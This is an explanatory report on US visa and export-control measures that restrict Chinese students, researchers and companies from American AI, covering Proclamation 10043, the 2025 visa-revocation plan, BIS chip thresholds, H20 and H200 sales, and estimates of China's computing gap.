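# US executive branch limits on Chinese AI researchers, students and access to models

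## The legal powers over visas and exports, and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Since 2020, US presidents and their departments have limited Chinese access to American artificial intelligence in two ways. Through visas, they decide which Chinese students and researchers may enter the country. Through export controls, they decide which chips, software and technical knowledge may go to China, or to Chinese nationals who are already in the United States. Congress granted both powers before 2020 and passed no new law for any of these measures:

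- May 29, 2020: President Trump signs Proclamation 10043, which bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on F visas (for students) or J visas (for exchange visitors).
- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the chip thresholds and applies them to more countries.
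- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. In May the new administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia built for China. It relents that summer.
- May 2025: The State Department announces a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.
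- January 2026: BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 to China case by case.
- June 2026: A Commerce Department letter leads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.
- November 2026: BIS extends the chip controls to data centres outside China that rent computing to Chinese companies.

### Two powers over visas

Both visa powers come from the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. Section 212(f) lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners after finding that their entry would be detrimental to US interests. The president sets the duration and needs no one else's approval. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a 212(f) ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries and required little beyond the finding itself. Proclamation 10043 uses this power. Because the power covers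 only entry, a proclamation doesn't expel anyone, but it can prevent a student who has lived in the United States for years from returning after a trip home if they need a new visa.

Section 221(i) lets the secretary of state or a consular officer revoke an existing visa at any time, at their discretion. A visa is only permission to travel to the border and ask for admission, so a student inside the country does not automatically lose legal status when the department revokes it. But revocation is a ground for deportation, and a court can review it only in a deportation case in which it is the only ground. The May 2025 plan relied on this section.

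### Export licences, and when knowledge is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of civilian and dual-use items, with a technical description of each. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS announces in advance whether it will normally refuse applications, which it calls a "presumption of denial", or decide them "case by case". The Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments first, so parts of the October 2022 rule took effect on the day BIS filed it.

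BIS has two tools for targeting particular organisations. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may send controlled US items only with a licence. A committee of several departments adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. The list includes the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, and Chinese universities such as the Harbin Institute of Technology. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence. BIS does not have to publish the letter, so the public often learns of one only when the company discloses it. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed a letter that stopped its sales of two AI chips to China about six weeks before the public rule.

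US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as design files or process recipes. A Chinese engineer at a Californian company may therefore need a licence to open a file that an American colleague can open without one. Training a model on a university's Nvidia chips is different, because a Chinese doctoral student who does so gets the results of the computation but learns nothing controlled about how to make the chips.

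Two exclusions exempt most university work from export controls. The first covers published information. The second covers technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. This second exclusion stops applying if a sponsor can block publication, and it does not cover a company's unpublished designs that a lab has on loan. But export law places almost no limits on who can work on an ordinary AI project intended for a conference, so the visa is the executive branch's main means of stopping a Chinese student from joining one.

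### The chip rule of October 2022

The 2022 controls aimed, in the words of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2022). The official reasons were military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. It added that military–civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development, made it harder to tell which products would end up in military use. The controls therefore applied to the whole country, whereas the Entity List had covered only named buyers.

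The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, or a computer containing one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse applications by default. Separate provisions covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS also claimed authority over chips from foreign factories that rely on certain US technology or software. Without that authority, the rule would not have covered its main target, Nvidia's leading chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

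A chip fell under the control only if it met both of two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on this measure:

score = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with numbers of different precision on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers reach the threshold of 4,800, as do 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, its main data-centre chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit figure gives the same result (624 × 8). The A100's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for link speed, so the chip met both conditions.

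Link speed was in the test because training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. Slow links make a chip worse for this work, though it remains fine for many other jobs. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both the link-speed and performance conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid only one. It released the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the same computing performance. The A800 still scored 4,992 but needed no licence. A similar variant of the next generation, the H800, followed. Good engineers could work around the slower links, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

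### What changed in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition. It kept the old performance threshold, now called "total processing performance". A score of 4,800 was enough on its own to trigger the control, so the A800, at 4,992, was covered.

A second threshold applies to performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the changes respond to the risk that buyers would combine many smaller chips to match the power of one restricted chip. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If its design were cut in half, each half would score only 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, but would still have a density of about 6.0. The 2023 rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a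 score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover both halves. A lower tier covered chips with middling scores and densities.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence | no licence |
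| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |

The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. License applications faced a presumption of denial if the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rule left a gap, because Chinese users could still rent time on the same chips in another country. When a commenter pointed this out, BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering a response.

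### Engineers under the chip rules

Neither rule stops a Chinese national in the United States from working on the restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that the new chip licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or reexports", and it kept that exclusion in 2023. Under these rules, a Chinese engineer in California may help design a processor that the employer may not ship to Shanghai. But older entries on the control list still require a licence to send technology for much chipmaking equipment and several other kinds of chip to China, and therefore to share it with Chinese nationals in the United States.

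The 2022 rule restricted engineers working in China through its limits on "US persons". The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, including a Chinese citizen with a green card who works at a plant in Wuhan. US persons now needed a licence to ship, service or help supply items for making advanced chips in China, even items that US export law did not otherwise cover. Earlier restrictions of this kind had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to weapons or military intelligence, but this one applied whether or not the engineer could tell what the chips were for. BIS would deny applications by default, except for plants whose owners were based in the United States or certain allied countries. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

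In practice, an engineer with US status at a Chinese chipmaker often had to give up either the job or the status. One commenter predicted that some would give up their status, with help from the Chinese government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in 2023 that it had no authority over immigration, and warned such people not to assume that they could return. It also narrowed the provision to exclude clerical work and carrying out decisions that someone else had already approved. Universities had feared that teaching Chinese students might count as "support" for Chinese chipmaking, so BIS wrote the exclusions for published information and fundamental research into the text.

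### Chip sales to China by late 2026

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. Its score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which part of the lower tier begins, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier under the other test. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence, a requirement imposed for this chip alone. By August the administration had agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

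The H200 decision went much further, since the chip scores more than three times the control threshold and more than six times the H20's score. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On their way from Taiwan, the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

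Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the delay was largely due to Beijing, which was issuing import licences one at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Sales picked up in the autumn, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong at the time because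 Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The same week, BIS extended its controls to rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement, in force since November 19, for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies above a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China.

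### China's computing gap

Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of China's largest for AI, illustrates how far these controls have held China back. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They counted cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

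The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The comparison also covers only two sites, not two countries, and leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. Production figures also suggest a large gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) combines Huawei's deficits in performance per chip and number of chips, and finds that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power. It attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to export controls.

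The standard objection is that the controls defeat themselves, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead and so fund its improvement. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a version of this case in an April 2026 interview, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The objection has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Huawei has learned to compensate for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them tightly together, in a home market under growing official pressure to buy Chinese. The objection also applies to software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found the programming tools for Chinese chips buggy and poorly documented, and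 predicted that developers would keep preferring Western chips when they could get them, but developers who cannot get them have a reason to help fix the tools.

The reply is that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that in September 2026 the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. More protected demand therefore does little for Huawei, at least for some years. Its output is limited by manufacturing, including the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory of this kind to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying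 the two figures for 2028 puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the same shortage to argue against selling China the H200, on the grounds that three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The paper's claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output looks exaggerated. If Huawei starts at a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, the claim holds only if Nvidia's output grows more than eightfold over the same period.

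The H200 episode also weakens the simplest form of the objection. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own industry, so lifting the ban did not restore China's old dependence on Nvidia. A defender of the objection can answer that the bans of 2022 and 2023 hardened Beijing's policy. But China was subsidising its chipmakers heavily well before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast they would have advanced without the controls. The two sides are also partly discussing different rules. The objection applies to chip sales, which determine how much money and engineering effort go to Huawei. The limits on chipmaking equipment determine how many chips Huawei can make with that money and effort, and selling H200s to China would leave those limits in place.

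## Who is barred under Proclamation 10043

Since June 1, 2020, officers deciding on visas for Chinese students and researchers have had to apply Proclamation 10043. In *Proclamation 10043* (2020), Trump wrote that Beijing uses some Chinese students, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, to collect American intellectual property. He suspended the entry of anyone who meets all five of these conditions:

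1. The person is a national of China. A Canadian citizen with the same education is not covered.
2. They want to enter on an F or J visa, to study or do research.
3. They are not coming for undergraduate study.
4. They have a link to an organisation in China. They receive funding from it, or they work, study or do research there or on its behalf, or they did so in the past.
5. That organisation "implements or supports" China's military–civil fusion strategy.

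A past job or degree counts however old it is, but funding counts only if it is current. The test does not cover what the applicant did at the organisation or intends to do in the United States. The White House promised in a 2020 fact sheet that the measure would not affect students who come "for legitimate reasons". Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration law firm that opposes the proclamation, calls this a misrepresentation. Under the proclamation's wording, the firm is right that a degree from a covered university is enough to bar someone whose reasons are legitimate.

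The exemptions cover permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, members of the US armed forces and their families, and some people travelling under international agreements. The government can also admit people for law enforcement reasons or in the national interest. The exemption that matters for most students covers fields that "would not contribute" to military–civil fusion. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security decide which fields qualify but have not published their decision. A State Department fact sheet names some fields that are not exempt, including AI, semiconductors, big data and quantum computing.

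The secretary of state has "sole discretion" to decide who is covered, and the State Department has not published a list of organisations. The proclamation stays in force until a president terminates it. It directs the secretary to consider revoking the visas of people already in the United States who meet its criteria.

### Which organisations support military–civil fusion

Trump defined military–civil fusion as action by or for the Chinese state "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. Read literally, this definition does not cover a university that designs missiles using only Chinese research. The Pentagon's definition lists six efforts, such as merging the civilian and defence industries and building military requirements into civilian infrastructure, and does not mention foreign technology. The State Department has described the policy most broadly, as aiming to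 put any technology available to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction at the regime's disposal, which would make almost every Chinese organisation a participant.

Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk compared these definitions in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They acknowledge that officials may have a consistent but undisclosed working definition, and that vagueness makes the rule harder for Beijing to evade. The vagueness also means applicants can't find out in advance whether the rule covers them.

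The CSET researchers had to guess which universities the department had in mind, and they settled on eleven. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", civilian universities with long-standing ties to the Chinese military and arms industry:

- Beihang University
- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
- Northwestern Polytechnical University
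- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises all seven. The other four are Tianjin University, Sichuan University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. By the end of 2020 all eleven were on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

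### How many people the proclamation stops

CSET's estimate starts from reports that Chinese universities publish on what their graduates do next. In 2019 the eleven universities had 86,109 graduates. Of these, 8,779 went abroad for further study, including an estimated 2,847 who went to the United States. Four of the universities gave no figure for the United States, so CSET assumed that 32 per cent of their students abroad had gone there, the average for the other seven. That assumption accounts for 1,353 of the 2,847.

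Zwetsloot and colleagues treat 2,847 as a minimum because it leaves out graduates who worked for a few years before applying, former employees of companies with military links, and students whom the department might bar for holding a Chinese government scholarship. Adding 150 to 2,150 people for these groups gives an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 a year, in which the researchers say they have low confidence. Unnamed officials gave reporters the same range in 2020, but this is weak confirmation because the number added is an assumption. The 2,847 figure is also not strictly a minimum, because it includes graduates in every subject, and the exemption for harmless fields should let some of them in.

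Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that the number of people blocked equals 16 to 27 per cent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start US graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year. That is slightly too high if some of the people counted as blocked study other subjects. Officials compared the number blocked with all 370,000 or so Chinese students in the country, which gives about 1 per cent. This is a worse comparison because the total includes undergraduates, whom the proclamation exempts, and students who arrived years earlier. About three-quarters of those affected are probably master's students.

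There are few official figures. A State Department spokeswoman said the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 8, 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Chodorow Law Offices cites State Department statistics showing 1,964 refusals in the fiscal year ending September 2021. That is well below CSET's range, but CSET also counted students who never apply because they expect a refusal, and the pandemic disrupted travel that year.

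According to the law firm, the department's statistics for fiscal 2022 obscure the number of refusals under the proclamation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the department had not disclosed student visa refusal rates by nationality for 2023 or 2024. The public therefore can't tell whether enforcement has grown or shrunk since 2021.

### Four test cases

A Chinese graduate of Beihang who is admitted to an American doctoral programme in machine learning can be barred without ever having worked on anything military. The applicant meets every condition if the department counts Beihang as a supporter of military–civil fusion, as it almost certainly does. The field exemption should apply if the same person wanted to study medieval history, but it doesn't cover AI, which is one of the fields the department has named. Unless the applicant has an American spouse, the only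 realistic way in is a national-interest exemption, which officials can refuse.

The proclamation exempts undergraduate study, but officers may not always have followed this exemption. In September 2020, a final-year undergraduate at the University of Illinois told Reuters that he had received a visa revocation notice. The only reason he could think of was that he had studied at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications before his second year.

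It is less clear whether the proclamation bars graduates of Tsinghua University. Tsinghua is not among CSET's eleven universities, but researchers have found military-affiliated labs there. The State Department has also written that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for classified weapons research, and Chodorow Law Offices counts Tsinghua among them. An officer could therefore refuse a Tsinghua graduate under the proclamation, but the department does not seem to have refused them as a group. Tsinghua is one of ten universities that together taught 41 per cent of the Chinese-educated students who earned American doctorates in 2017. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that also barring graduates of these and similar universities would block more than half of all new Chinese doctoral students. The 1,964 refusals recorded in one year seem too few for a bar that broad, even allowing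 for the pandemic.

Whether the proclamation bars a former Alibaba or Baidu engineer became less certain on June 10, 2026, when the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies". The list has 188 companies, including both of these. According to Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, the Pentagon describes each company as a "military-civil fusion contributor", so visa officers now have an official finding in nearly the same words as the proclamation. Because past employment counts, this could affect someone who left Baidu ten years ago.

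But the Pentagon applied a different test. It listed both companies for their affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the law behind the list counts research partnerships with the ministry as affiliation. The ministry supervises the Seven Sons, but it is also China's ordinary regulator of industry and telecoms. The proclamation's definition requires that an entity divert foreign technology to the military, and the Pentagon did not have to find that Alibaba does so. Alibaba is suing to get off the list. The law firm's title is therefore a prediction about how officers will behave, and the State Department has not announced such a policy. If the prediction is right, the US will refuse student visas to former employees of a company it has approved to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

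Finally, suppose that the Beihang graduate applies for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Proclamation 10043 would not apply, because it covers only F and J visas. Universities sponsor H-1B visas, so the same person could in principle work in the lab that they could not join as a student. The obstacle is cost, because in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, whatever the worker's nationality. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 as a tax Congress had never authorised, as Mehta, Zhanatova and Box (2026) explain in *Federal Court Strikes Down Trump's $100,000 H‑1B Fee*. The matter isn't settled, since Trump issued another proclamation on these workers that September, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026).

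### Does affiliation predict espionage?

The case for the bar has three premises: Beijing uses some students to collect technology, students' affiliations show which ones, and refusing those students visas denies China knowledge it could not get otherwise.

There is reasonable evidence that some students and researchers gather information for Beijing. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the Senate that almost every FBI field office was seeing "nontraditional collectors" in universities, including professors, scientists and students. Even Chodorow Law Offices says it has seen security checks catch scientists with hidden ties to the People's Liberation Army. Daniel Golden, an investigative journalist whom the firm quotes, objects that the vast majority of Chinese students come only to learn. That is compatible with the government's case, since a few collectors in the right labs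 could do serious harm. But neither Wray nor the proclamation indicates how many collectors there are, and the second premise depends heavily on that number.

If one Chinese graduate student in 1,000 collected information for Beijing, and graduates of the eleven universities were ten times as likely to do so, refusing 3,000 of those graduates would stop 30 collectors and 2,970 other people. These rates are invented because no real ones are public, but they show that even if attending one of these universities does predict risk, nearly everyone refused on that basis could be innocent. A graduate of one of the targeted universities said in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese students prepare to sue after Trump law blocks path* that undergraduates and most graduate students there have no part in confidential projects. Students may also choose these universities simply because they are among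 China's best. CSET's researchers say nobody knows how much military links influence that choice.

A defender of the proclamation can answer that visa officers can't read intentions, and that one stolen weapons technology might harm the country more than 99 mistaken refusals. Students could also help China's military without spying. Many graduates of the Seven Sons go on to work for state-owned arms companies or the military, so a student who learns honestly in California may later use the knowledge in a missile lab. Affiliation probably predicts such work better than it predicts theft. But the employment pattern describes the universities' graduates in general, not the minority who choose to study in America, many of whom stay after their degrees.

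Screening by affiliation also misses people, because some departments and labs at universities outside the eleven do military work, and Beijing could recruit students from those universities instead. Wray described the threat as coming from "across basically every discipline" and from Chinese society as a whole. If he was right, collectors are less likely to cluster in a few engineering schools. The bar may also fall on the wrong group within those schools, since China experts and university officials told CSET's researchers that visiting researchers pose a higher risk on average than students.

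Before Proclamation 10043, the State Department had a gap in its powers to refuse visas. Visa officers could already refuse anyone they had reason to believe was coming to break export law, and a security check called Visas Mantis screened applicants in sensitive fields. But a student who learns from unclassified university research usually breaks no export law, and in 2018 the department told the Senate that its powers to refuse risky Chinese students were inadequate. One objection is that this research is mostly published anyway. The best reply is that papers leave out much of what people learn by working in a lab, such as how to keep a delicate process running or why earlier attempts failed.

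That reply is more convincing for chipmaking or jet engines than for machine learning, where researchers often publish their code with their papers. The most valuable unpublished knowledge about training large AI models is inside companies, which hire foreign engineers on work visas. For AI, the proclamation therefore restricts access to universities, where research is more open, and leaves companies to rely on export controls and their own security.

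### Why the proclamation has survived

President Biden could have revoked the proclamation himself, and university associations pressed his administration to do so. The US embassy in Beijing defended the measure in 2021, telling the South China Morning Post that China exploited the openness of American universities and that the bar affected less than 2 per cent of Chinese applicants for student and exchange visas. Wang Chang, an immigration lawyer quoted in the same article, thought the rule was too low a priority because it affected only 3,000 to 5,000 people a year. Both are plausible reasons for Biden's decision to leave it in place. The proclamation also had no expiry date, so he never had to decide whether to renew it.

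In June 2022, 17 people with Chinese names and a professor, Yuliy Baryshnikov, sued over the proclamation in federal court in Illinois. Their lawyer told The Vanderbilt Hustler (*Vanderbilt PhD candidate joins lawsuit against restrictive immigration law*, 2022) that the government had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets standards for how agencies make and apply policy. Judge Colin Bruce refused to block the proclamation that October (Ferguson, 2022, *Ill. Professor, Students Can't Halt Chinese Student Visa Ban*). He dismissed the case in June 2023, finding no conflict between the policy and immigration law (Varona, 2023, *Trump's China Directive Found To Support, Not Supplant, INA*). The docket on PacerMonitor (2022) shows that the court had paused the exchange of evidence in April 2023, so the case ended without a trial or any forced disclosure of the department's criteria.

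A student who challenges a single refusal also faces consular nonreviewability, a doctrine under which courts generally will not review an officer's decision on a particular visa. Two 2026 rulings on other entry bans suggest that some lawsuits can avoid this doctrine. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Green Card Seekers' Travel Ban Suit Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports that Judge Tanya Chutkan held that the doctrine protects individual decisions but not the State Department's policies. In *Al-Shakliah v. Rubio*, where the plaintiffs alleged among other things that national-interest exemptions were unavailable in practice, the court found that the doctrine barred much of the case but not all.

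Chinese applicants could use the same approach to challenge the department's unpublished criteria as a policy. They would still have to win on the merits, which would be difficult because the Supreme Court deferred to the president in *Trump v. Hawaii*. A claim that the department misapplies the proclamation, for instance by ignoring the exemption for undergraduates, looks more promising than another challenge to the president's power to issue it.

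## The 2025 plan to revoke Chinese student visas and its effect on research talent

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan that could affect far more Chinese students than Proclamation 10043. In a two-sentence statement, he promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields", and to scrutinize all future applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. National Law Review's *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025) reprints the statement in full. The day before the announcement, Rubio had stopped the scheduling of new visa interviews for students from every country, Ma and Binkley (2025) reported in *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*.

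Rubio defined neither criterion. *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reports that his spokesperson, Tammy Bruce, declined the next day to give examples of critical fields. Boston University's notice to students, *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025), warned that the State Department had issued no guidance on what counted as a critical field or how it would judge eligibility. Because Rubio wrote "including", the two criteria were only examples, and a student who met neither could still lose their visa. He did not legally need to define the criteria, since section 221(i) leaves revocation to his discretion.

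### Critical fields and party connections

Whereas Proclamation 10043 turns on Chinese institutions and exempts undergraduates, Rubio's criteria concern the student's own subject and political ties, at any level of study. The two tests can give different answers for the same person:

| Student from China | Proclamation 10043 | May 2025 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang graduate starting a doctorate in machine learning | almost certainly barred | at risk on almost any list of critical fields |
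| Undergraduate in computer science | exempt | at risk if the list includes computing |
| Master's student in urban planning with no link to a covered institution | not barred | at risk under one existing government list |
| Undergraduate in art history whose mother is a party member | exempt | at risk if a parent counts as a "connection" |

In *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, Guerra (2025) of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, estimated how many people each reading of the plan would affect. The White House's National Science and Technology Council lists 18 critical technologies, from AI to outer space, and an official who used the whole list could cover nearly any degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). In 2018–19, about 32 per cent of Chinese undergraduates and 59 per cent of Chinese graduate students were in STEM subjects. Guerra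 applied these shares to 2023–24 enrolment and estimated that this reading would affect more than 100,000 of the 283,025 students from China and Hong Kong.

A list limited to subjects such as missile design, nuclear engineering and cryptography would affect between several hundred and 2,000 graduate students. The number of students affected could therefore vary at least fiftyfold, depending on a definition that nobody had published. The government also has an older Technology Alert List for visa screening, with 15 categories that include some kinds of urban planning.

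"Connections" to the party is a vague standard that could cover many ordinary applicants. Guerra writes that students at elite Chinese schools almost automatically join the Young Pioneers in primary school and the Communist Youth League in secondary school and university, and that some then join the party, which many see as a career credential. If League membership counted, few graduates of China's best universities would be safe from revocation. US immigration law has a narrower test for green cards, which bars party members but excuses membership that was involuntary or ended before the age of 16. That test doesn't apply to student visas, and Rubio did not say whether he would use it.

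Revoking visas from students with a parent in the Chinese Communist Party would affect fewer students. The party has about 99 million members, or 7 per cent of the population. Guerra assumes that membership is two to three times as common in families that send children abroad, and estimates that roughly 40,000 to 55,000 students have a parent in the party. The multiplier is a guess, and the estimate may be too low because most students have two parents who could be members.

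Guerra's overall estimate of more than 150,000 students appears to be the sum of the STEM group and the group with party-member parents, which would count students in both groups twice. If party-member parents are equally common in all subjects, the two groups together contain about 128,000 to 137,000 people, still nearly half of all Chinese students in the country.

### From revocation to 600,000 places

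Within two weeks, Trump made student visas part of a trade deal. On June 11 he announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths in return for the United States letting Chinese students attend its universities, something he said had "always been good with me". The State Department did not respond when asked whether Rubio's announcement still applied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas* (2025).

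On August 25 Trump said that the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students. Associated Press (2025) noted that this was more than twice the number then enrolled. It is also far above the record of 372,532, set in 2019–20. The White House did not immediately explain the figure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the idea, saying that 15 per cent of American colleges would close without these students. Some of Trump's most loyal supporters, including Steve Bannon, attacked it. Trump added the next day that officials would still "check" who was coming.

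Trump's remarks contradicted the tone of Rubio's plan, but he did not say what would happen to students in critical fields. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* classifies the May announcement as a final agency directive that took effect the day Rubio made it. Some Republicans wanted broader revocations. In July 2026, after Trump accused Beijing of interfering in American elections, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Rubio to cancel the student and exchange visas of all Chinese nationals enrolled in the United States (Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*).

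Other measures and proposals in 2026 covered foreign students of every nationality. One set a fixed limit on the length of stay, but a federal judge blocked it on September 14, according to the University at Buffalo. Trump had also floated a $100,000 fee for staying to work after graduation, according to Times Higher Education's *US ‘no longer place students want to go’ after latest visa rules*.

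### How many students lost visas

The State Department says it revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, out of more than 100,000 visas of all kinds, mostly after encounters with the police over alleged crimes. The American Institute of Physics reports that further details are unavailable, and no official count by nationality or field of study appears to be public.

The total does limit how large the plan's direct effect could have been that year. If more than half of the 8,000 revocations were over crime, fewer than 4,000 were for other reasons. Even if all of those visas had belonged to Chinese students, only about 1.5 per cent of the Chinese students in the country would have lost one. The real share must be lower, because Higher Ed Dive reports that the department revoked 200 to 300 student visas over alleged links to terrorism, and students from other countries lost visas too.

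In August 2025 a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that US officers had interrogated arriving Chinese students at length, revoked the visas of some and banned them from the country because they "might endanger national security". The Associated Press reported the complaint, along with the Chinese embassy's claim that officers had detained one student for more than 80 hours. These cases could equally have arisen under security powers that predate the 2025 plan.

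The closest thing to a count by nationality predates Rubio's announcement. In April 2025, NAFSA, an association of international educators, collected more than 1,400 reports of students and scholars who had lost their visas or their records in the government's student database. India accounted for 301 of the reports and China for 285, or about a fifth, slightly less than China's share of all foreign students.

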